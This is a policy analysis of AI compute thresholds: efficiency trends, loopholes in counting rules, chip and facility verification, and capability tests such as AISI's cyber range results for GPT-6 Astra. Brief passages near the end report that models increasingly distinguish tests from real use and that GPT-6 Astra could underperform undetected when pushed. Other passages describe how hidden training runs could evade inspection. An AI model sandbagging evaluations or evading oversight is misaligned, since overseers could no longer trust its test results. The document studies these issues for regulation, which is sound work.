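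Ho's best guess is that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, counting post-training improvements, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Ho also gives a reason to doubt so high a figure. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold yearly gain would make it about a million times more efficient, although the two models' designs are not very different. Ho suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, including text that stronger models write, and that scale explains much of the rest, but is not sure that these account for all of it. A simpler comparison implies a lower rate of two- to fivefold a year, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does much better on a broad test of knowledge.

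| Method | Central estimate of g | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling law with a time trend, models from 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 originally, 1.5–64 with updated data (95%) |
| Experiments on small models, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 | – |
| Fixed data and model size | 1.6 | – |
| Cheapest model at each capability level | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted mean) | 2–200 around an overall guess of 20 (80%) |
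| Ho's overall judgement, February 2026 | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

These methods don't all measure the same thing, and none fully captures post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. For planning, it seems reasonable to assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2 to 10 each year. After five years, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the slow rate and 10^21 at the fast one, so a threshold lowered on a fixed schedule would probably be badly wrong by then. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose lowering the threshold only when a model reaches a given score with less compute, which avoids having to guess the rate.

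### The price of using AI is falling faster

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling 13-fold a year. That figure describes the price of running a finished model, not the compute needed to train one, so 13 is the wrong value for g in the formula. With that value, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would appear to fall below the EU's threshold in 11 months.

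Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

Better algorithms explain part of that fall, but so do cheaper chips and competition between sellers. The price of a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a level of performance that nobody else offers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these causes by looking only at open models, to control for competition, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic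 progress (v2)*. That rate is similar to several estimates for training, but it describes the efficiency of running models.

The price of using a model can fall while its training compute rises. Training a small model on a lot of text, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B, takes more compute than training a larger model to the same performance, but the small model is cheaper to run. The extra training compute also brings the model closer to the threshold.

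### Distillation, reinforcement learning and longer answers

Like better algorithms, distillation weakens the link between training compute and capability. Developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. At that ratio, the student of a 10^26 FLOP model would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU's threshold. The European Commission lets developers leave the teacher's own training out of the count.

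DistilBERT is a small, old model, and the savings on a frontier model may be much lower. Distillation also needs a teacher model, so somebody has to cross the threshold before others can use distillation to get the same capability below it. Ho points out that if the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to match that model but does not help anyone surpass it.

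Developers built reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is trained to favor the ones that work. On some science and mathematics benchmarks, this improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

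GPT-5 would therefore have had a lower total than the weaker model before it, even under a rule that counts post-training compute. Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably take more compute again.

Reasoning models also use more inference compute, which doesn't add to training compute. Unlike a better algorithm, though, extra inference costs money with every use, so the gain goes mainly to those who can pay. The 13-fold figure matters here because, at that rate, performance that costs $100 an answer today would cost $1 in less than two years. Hardware capacity for running AI agents is also growing, by 4.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

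### More models cross the same line

The largest training runs have been getting bigger even as algorithms have become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. A threshold that only the largest models exceed one year will therefore cover many ordinary models a few years later.

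To forecast the number of models, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that, and divided this share among large and small models in roughly the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median of 1,000 simulations for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

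| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The intervals also contained the true counts for 2020 to 2023. This supports the forecast less than Kumar and Manning think, because they had fitted the model to data from those same years.

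Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts instead from investment in the largest training run, but its figure of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 is close to theirs. For 2030 it projects 235, or 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms.

#### The forecast so far

Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the latest from mid-2025, and could not rule out another 22. That fits the forecast of 23 models at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later. The forecast for 10^26 FLOP looks too high. Only two models on Epoch AI's list have a compute figure above that level, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Adding Grok 4 brings the count to three, the bottom of the forecast interval for the end of 2025, although several models on the list have no compute figure and might also qualify.

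Evidence from 2026 also suggests that fewer models have crossed 10^26 FLOP than the forecast's median of 24, since McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models used less than that. In September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, so no publicly known model had reached 10^27. Zero is within the forecast's interval, and developers publish so little that a larger run could have gone unreported. They have the money for one. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though that also pays for experiments and for serving customers.

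Better algorithms also make it harder to count the models above a threshold. When a developer discloses nothing, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For models whose compute it knows, these estimates are typically off by a factor of 2.2. The method works only while a given score implies a given amount of compute. Epoch AI declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because algorithms had improved since the models it would have used for comparison, so the estimate would probably have been too high.

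### Who gains from better efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of rising efficiency: an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which every developer gets better performance from the same investment.

Suppose some capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and g is 3. A leading developer with that much compute has the capability now. A developer with 10^25 FLOP gets it after 2.1 years, and one with 10^24 after 4.2 years. This is the access effect, which the erosion formula measures. After 2.1 years, the leader can also use the same 10^26 FLOP to train a model that would take 10^27 with today's methods. That model may have abilities that nobody has seen before or tested for.

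The leader is unlikely to stay at 10^26 FLOP. If its training compute also grows fivefold a year, its effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency) grows 15-fold a year. By the time the developer with 10^25 FLOP catches up with today's frontier, the leader's effective compute will be about 290 times what it is now.

Small developers may catch up even more slowly than this, because the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured went mostly to those with the most compute. At 10^16 FLOP, progress from 2012 to 2023 may have been only about 20-fold. Distillation, however, helps followers by letting them learn from the leader's model without repeating the work. DeepSeek-V3, the best open pretrained model when it appeared at the end of 2024, used a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* credits this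 saving to three changes to the model's design and training. The largest Llama 3 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the compute used to reach similar performance fell from above the EU's threshold to below it in about five months.

### Lower the threshold or raise it?

Whether a government should raise or lower the threshold over time depends on its aim. To catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon, it has to lower the threshold as efficiency improves, because the access effect keeps bringing that ability within reach of developers with less compute. If it wants to watch the most advanced models, where new dangers are likely to appear first, it has to raise the threshold as training runs grow. Otherwise its staff will spend more and more time on models that are no longer near the frontier.

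A single compute threshold cannot track both a fixed level of capability and the largest training runs for long. If the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP, efficiency improves threefold a year, and training runs grow fivefold a year, then after three years a government that wants to cover the same capabilities would want the threshold at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A government that wants to cover only the largest runs would want it above 10^28 FLOP.

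Raising the threshold on a schedule is risky because it can outpace actual training runs. Suppose a regulator had set it at 10^26 when Grok-3 came out in February 2025 and raised it fivefold a year. By December 2026 it would be about 1.8 × 10^27, higher than any publicly known training run. Kumar and Manning instead examine a threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest actual run. They expect this to cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The regulator would have to know the size of the largest run to apply it.

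Raising the threshold also ends oversight of older kinds of model just as they become cheap to build. Heim and Koessler accept this if experience shows that such models pose limited risk. If testing has shown they are dangerous, cheaper training is a reason to watch them more closely.

Lowering the threshold gets harder every year. If it were cut to a third each year, after five years it would stand at about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which roughly 100 A100 chips could perform in a year at typical utilisation. Many universities and small companies could afford that. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. A government could still ask hundreds of developers to file a short notice, but it would need some measure other than compute to decide which of their models to test.

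## How can a compute threshold be avoided, and how can it be checked?

A developer can keep a model's official total below a compute threshold if some of the work behind the model isn't counted. The developer might build on an older model, train on another model's outputs, or spend more compute on generating answers and less on training. These are ordinary engineering practices, so a gap in the counting rules can let a capable model through even if nobody meant to avoid the law. People also tend to shift their effort towards whatever a rule leaves out, as they did with cruisers and warheads. Lawmakers can close most of the gaps by counting more of the work behind a model. Someone still has to check the total, though, which is much harder for a rival government than for a regulator with access to the developer's records.

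### What belongs in the total

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined four ways to get more capability from less training compute, estimated how much compute they save, and proposed a correction for each. They wrote in February, five months before the European Commission published its guidelines on counting compute. The table compares the Commission's rules with their proposals.

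| Does it count? | European Commission | Pistillo and Villalobos |
|---|---|---|
| Training of an earlier model that the developer enlarges or merges | Yes | Count it, and also lower the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP or even 2 × 10^24 |
| Generating training data | Yes, unless the data are public | – |
| Training of a "teacher" model | No | Cover the student if the teacher was above the threshold, or lower the student's threshold tenfold |
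| Post-training by the original developer | Yes | Only above 15% of the original compute (proposed for the US) |
| Extra inference compute | No | Convert it into training compute |

#### Enlarging an older model

In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos collected, expansion saved 20% to 76% of the compute, depending on the technique. Many of those experiments used small, old models such as BERT and GPT-2, so the range may not hold for frontier models.

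Expanding a small model into a larger one can keep a developer under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in two ways. If a law counted each stage separately, a developer could spend 6 × 10^24 FLOP on the small model and the same again on enlarging it without passing the threshold at either stage. The Commission's rule prevents this by requiring the developer to include the compute behind any parameters it reuses. But expansion can also take less compute than training from scratch. If it saves 50%, a developer needs only 9 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model trained from scratch with 1.8 × 10^25, and so stays under the threshold even when all the compute is counted.

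Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the threshold for enlarged models. If enlarging a model saves a share *s* of the compute, a threshold of *T* becomes *T* × (1 − *s*). The EU's threshold of 10^25 would fall to 8 × 10^24 at a 20% saving, 5 × 10^24 at 50% and 2.4 × 10^24 at 76%.

#### Learning from another model

When a model is trained on data generated by another model (the "teacher"), the European Commission counts the compute used to generate the data but not the compute used to train the teacher. It exempts generated data that are publicly available, because they may be indistinguishable from other public material.

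A teacher model with a trillion parameters uses about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens of training data for a student model, at two operations per parameter for each token. If training the student takes another 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the student's total is 5 × 10^24, half the EU's threshold of 10^25, even if training the teacher took 10^26.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two corrections, of which the tenfold reduction has the weaker basis. It relies partly on students being up to ten times smaller than their teachers, which isn't the same as taking a tenth of the compute, and the savings they cite range from 60% to fiftyfold. Covering every student of a teacher above the threshold avoids this estimate, but the regulator has to know about the teacher, which the developer may never release. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential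 to a product or service, but whether training a student qualifies is debatable.

#### Post-training

The Commission treats the main pretraining run and all later work by the developer, or on its behalf, as part of the development of a single model, so post-training compute counts even after release. A model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining therefore crosses the threshold once post-training passes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer may leave out auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

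California's vetoed 2024 bill counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26 FLOP. A model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 4 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning would not have been covered by that bill, but would be covered by the state's present law.

Pistillo and Villalobos wanted the United States to ignore fine-tuning until it exceeded 15% of the original compute. Most fine-tuning is far smaller, and the Hugging Face site alone hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, too many for a regulator to follow. They chose 15% as the point at which extra training detectably improves a model. Loss varies by about 1% by chance, they reasoned, so a 2% fall would be a real improvement. A power law with an exponent of 0.15 then gives

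0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more compute.

This derivation is flawed because only the part of the loss above the floor follows a power law in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that part is about 0.155 out of 1.845, and cutting the whole loss by 2% would take nearly six times the compute. Average loss is also a poor measure of what fine-tuning does. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. Counting all post-training compute is the safer rule for the original developer, who already has the records.

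#### Compute spent on answers

Inference compute is the largest remaining gap in a training-compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the standard amount of compute on each request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding. The two propose counting the extra inference compute as its equivalent in training compute. They estimate that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per request. If its developer raised that to 10^14 FLOP, the law would, under their proposal, treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP.

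But the inference compute a model uses depends on the user, who may let it work for a second or a week. The developer of a downloadable model can't control this. Testing a model with generous inference compute seems more practical than adjusting its training compute total.

Correcting for savings also makes the total harder to agree on. Governments can count the operations a developer performed from its records, but they would have to estimate how many it would have used without the savings. Two governments could argue over whether expansion saves 20% or 76%, much as Washington's experts argued over the correction for Soviet nuclear tests. Rules that count actual operations are therefore preferable, even though they leave some gaps.

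### When another company modifies the model

Even a complete count of training compute doesn't determine who is responsible when an independent company modifies another developer's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that company becomes the modified model's provider, with legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) stresses that this test applies only to other companies, because the original developer's later work never creates a new model.

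The new provider usually has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the added training data. But if the original model counted as posing systemic risk, the new provider takes on the full systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

The Commission made the limit relative to the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. A company could therefore use almost 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP to modify a model the size of Grok 4 without becoming its provider, although a new model needs only 10^25 FLOP to exceed the systemic-risk threshold. A modifier that cannot learn or estimate the original compute has to use a third of the legal threshold instead, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. For a model the size of Grok 4, that is one-fiftieth of the limit for a company that knows the original compute.

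The rule can also miss a model whose training is split between companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is above 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original, so neither company has exceeded the threshold that applies to it. If the second company was acting on behalf of the first, all the compute counts as the first company's, and the first company must notify the Commission.

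For affiliated companies, the answer therefore depends on who is acting for whom, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the model's parameters. Adding up the compute of all companies under common ownership would be simpler. The Commission has some room to deal with such cases, because the one-third figure is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

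The one-third rule appears to remain the European Commission's position. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats it, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) treated the guidelines as current in July 2026. The EU amended the AI Act that year to deal with problems such as missing technical standards (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the compute threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to one. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

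### What a regulator can check at home

A regulator can check a model's compute by asking the developer. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Developers have to report their compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how they reached it. The Commission accepts a 30% error, so if a developer honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be almost 1.2 × 10^25.

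Cloud companies' billing records show the most compute a customer could have used for training, but not how many chip-hours went to experiments or to answering users. If a customer rents from several companies, the regulator has to combine the companies' records to see the total. A developer with its own data centres has no cloud bills to check.

### What a rival government can see from outside

A rival government can't demand these records, so it has to look for chips and buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight sets of proposals for enforcing or verifying international AI agreements. It divides the work into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored facilities, and finding hidden chips. The first task gets the most attention in the proposals.

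Epoch AI has used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But investigators who know a chip's owner don't always know its location, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

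Satellites can find large facilities by their cooling equipment. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions and the time each facility would need for a training run, assuming its chips are NVIDIA H100s running at 40% of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second.

| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 1 month | 3 days | Difficult to conceal |
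| 10,000 | 10 MW | 10 months | 1 month | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 10 months | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 80 years | 8 years | Fits in a 12-metre container, with nothing distinctive outside |

Satellites could therefore probably spot a single site able to reach California's threshold within a year, but could easily miss one able to reach the EU's. The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single open-source study, whose classifier found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. These estimates also assume that nobody is hiding a facility. Koopmanschap and Barten think even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if it were deliberately concealed.

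Electricity records have similar limits, and getting them usually requires the utility's help. AI data centres draw steady power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants. Neither satellites nor power records show what the chips are computing, so a facility that spent ten months serving customers could look much like one that trained a 10^26 FLOP model.

### What requires cooperation

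Outsiders cannot learn what the chips did without access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre logs its chips' work, inspectors confirm enough of the log, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to complete a prohibited training run.

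In a year, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed can perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. To rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for about 20% of the chip-hours. That share rises to 92% for a run of 10^25 FLOP and to more than 99% for 10^24. Developers may also be able to spread one run over many sites, in which case inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours at all of them.

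Confirming the log is difficult. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work, but only on computers that both governments trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. Classifying work by its power use would probably fail against a determined state. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but an external link that is too slow for distributed training, though fast enough to send text answers. Inspectors would need physical access to check this, but wouldn't have to see any code.

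#### What works now

Scher and Thiergart thought physical inspections could begin immediately, given the political will. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none were removed. A registry of owners and locations would take less than a year to set up. New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced kinds.

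Chips that report their own location were further from being ready. A chip could prove roughly where it was by answering timed signals from servers around the world. But anyone who extracted its private key, the secret code that identifies it, could make another chip answer in its place. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected sufficiently secure new chips to take at least two years. They thought a secure add-on for existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Regulators still rely mainly on developers' own figures.

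Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known facilities and new chips, which they consider technically solvable problems today. As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site, and governments can halt chip production, because one company makes the essential lithography machines and three make the high-bandwidth memory. But shutting everything down is easier than catching prohibited training while allowing permitted work. Scher and Thiergart judge such selective enforcement difficult, and think most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

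### Verification gets harder as algorithms improve

If algorithms become two to ten times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^24 in two to seven years. A ten-month training run would then need 100 H100s instead of 10,000. Faster chips would further shrink the facility needed.

The number of places to search would also grow. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 MW. A 100-chip facility could pass for one of millions of ordinary commercial electricity customers. They conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail before the other two tasks do.

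They expect monitoring at known sites to hold up better, because inspectors can watch each chip. That is true if the inspectors watch every chip all the time. If they check only a sample of the work, the share of it they must confirm rises towards 100% as the threshold falls.

Tracking new chips depends less on the threshold. If every new chip goes straight to a monitored site, inspectors have to find existing chips that are hidden only once, when the agreement begins. Both reports favour following chips through the supply chain over searching for secret buildings. Governments that might want such an agreement have a reason to register chips before they settle on a threshold, because inspectors will have to find any that go missing in the meantime.

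## Are measured capabilities a better trigger?

A capability threshold covers a model based on what it can do, regardless of its training compute. It could cover a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, a small model trained on a larger model's outputs, or a model that needs hours of inference to get its best results. Nobody has to estimate how much compute a better algorithm saved. Test results are also a more direct sign of danger than training compute, since a model that can break into a well-defended network is worrying even if it took little compute to train.

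Testers can give the same test to models from different developers, including developers who publish nothing about their training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has used hacking tests to compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with frontier models. AISI found that the best open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed. The comparison ran only to February 2026, before the leading closed models improved sharply.

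However, capability tests cannot reveal a hidden model, because testers need access to a model to test it. Two governments that distrust each other would still have to look for chips to find one.

### How companies write capability thresholds

Most capability thresholds appear in frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which companies describe how they will manage risks as their models improve. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. A typical threshold describes an ability in some field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and sets out what the company must do once a model has it.

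OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out whole attacks that use "novel strategies" against "hardened targets". A model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

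The threshold contains no number or named test, so OpenAI's staff have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a target must be to count as "hardened". In Kaplow's terms, it is closer to a standard than a rule, although the staff can use test results when they apply it.

Companies sometimes act before they are sure that a model has a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An obligation that applies whenever tests can't rule out such an ability will cover some harmless models, but developers can't use an inconclusive test to avoid it.

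### The first "Critical" model

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. It had released the first model it treated as High only in February. OpenAI's evidence included a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws. In separate tests led by experts, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

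OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it improved the safeguards. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and at first let only a small group of testers use the most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies of it and required an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks that summer, but it did so because of the Hugging Face incident, not the threshold.

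GPT-6 Astra went on general release on 3 September, two days after the announcement. OpenAI had written the threshold, decided that the model met it and judged that the new safeguards were good enough.

#### AISI's test

Independent evidence followed on 1 December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported how three OpenAI models had done on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated network that testers ask a model to break into, and this one represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

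In its earlier ranges, AISI planted a weak route for models to find. It planted none in this one because it wanted to learn whether a model could find a way through by itself (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
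| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The samples are small, but the models clearly differ. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

Some of the conditions made the task easier than a real attack. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the network was smaller than a typical company's and had no security team on duty. A setup error also gave the models access to some internal resources that AISI had meant to block, although neither model got login credentials. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That is the right condition for measuring capability, but it means the test doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the models.

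AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. That seems fair for the second of OpenAI's two conditions, which concerns new strategies against hardened targets. The models had to work out their own route, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. The results are much weaker evidence for the first condition, which requires success against many real systems, because they come from one simulated network.

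The results of a test by the security company Irregular are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier, "Elite". The improvement is large, but someone could cite the lack of Elite solutions to argue that GPT-6 Astra falls short of "Critical". GPT-6 Astra also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty ratings may be a poor guide to what is hard for a model.

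### Results can come too late

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, finishing on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and AISI published its results two weeks later. By then GPT-6 Astra had been available for almost three months. OpenAI had already applied its Critical safeguards, so the delay may have done little harm in this case. But if the duty had depended on AISI's published result, both models would have been in use before the duty began.

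Developers can shorten the delay by testing unfinished models. OpenAI had warned before September that Astra might reach the Critical level, and it held back some of the work while it gathered evidence. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, and its list of publications, *Scheming research*, includes a call for outside assessment of training runs. When Apollo assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, it also examined pre-release versions of the model.

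Compute could set the timetable for testing. For example, a rule might require a new round of tests each time a model's training compute doubles. The safeguards would still depend on the results, but the developer couldn't put off the tests until it had a finished product to sell. Pretraining loss is also available early, though it is a less direct guide to any particular danger.

### Effort, tools and budget

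A model's score also depends on how much effort the testers put in, including how long they let it run. GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, so at least six of its 11 successful runs took at least that long. If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, it would have recorded those runs as failures, while GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded in at least half of its runs. With a pass mark of 50%, the time limit alone would have made GPT-6 Astra fail and GPT-6.2 Astra pass.

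When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on earlier ranges, it allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. Performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected more tokens to improve it further, so the result was a lower bound on what the model could do.

Attackers can also buy more with the same budget each year. Roodman and Bye estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold annually. At that rate, a $429 attack would cost about $33 a year later. GPT-6.2 Astra cut the median cost to $168 less than three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. Testers who want a result to hold for a year should therefore give the model much more compute than an attacker could afford today.

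The parties to an agreement could specify a standard budget and set of tools for testing. These wouldn't match the conditions of any real attack, just as a warship's standard displacement doesn't match its actual weight at sea, but they would make results comparable. The budget and tools would have to be generous, or a model could pass as safe only because the testers stopped too soon.

A developer or a model can also understate an ability. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to do so.

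### Tests wear out

Benchmarks stop being useful when models get nearly everything right, which is known as saturation. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, so a more capable model could not score any higher.

The Zero Energy range may already be too easy to be useful as well, since both Astra models beat it the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

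A saturated test can still work as a trigger. If a duty begins at 50% on some benchmark and every new model scores 98%, the duty applies to all of them. But testers can no longer use that benchmark to tell which of those models needs heavier safeguards. They need a harder one, and if it takes five months to build, the leading models may have changed by the time it is ready.

Scores can also be too high. A benchmark's questions or answers may have been in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. OpenAI suspected that ExploitBench was contaminated and built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The newer flaws may also have been harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. A 50% threshold would have covered the model under the old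 version but not the new one.

#### Average scores and reliability

A score can measure how often a model succeeds, or only whether it ever does. Irregular reported both kinds for GPT-6 Astra. The model's average success rate on one set of tests, CyScenarioBench, was 59%. On another set, it solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once, but that score doesn't show how often it failed at the same challenges.

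The relevant measure of a dangerous ability is usually the most a model can do, because an attacker can keep trying. A model that fails half the time could still be dangerous, since five independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

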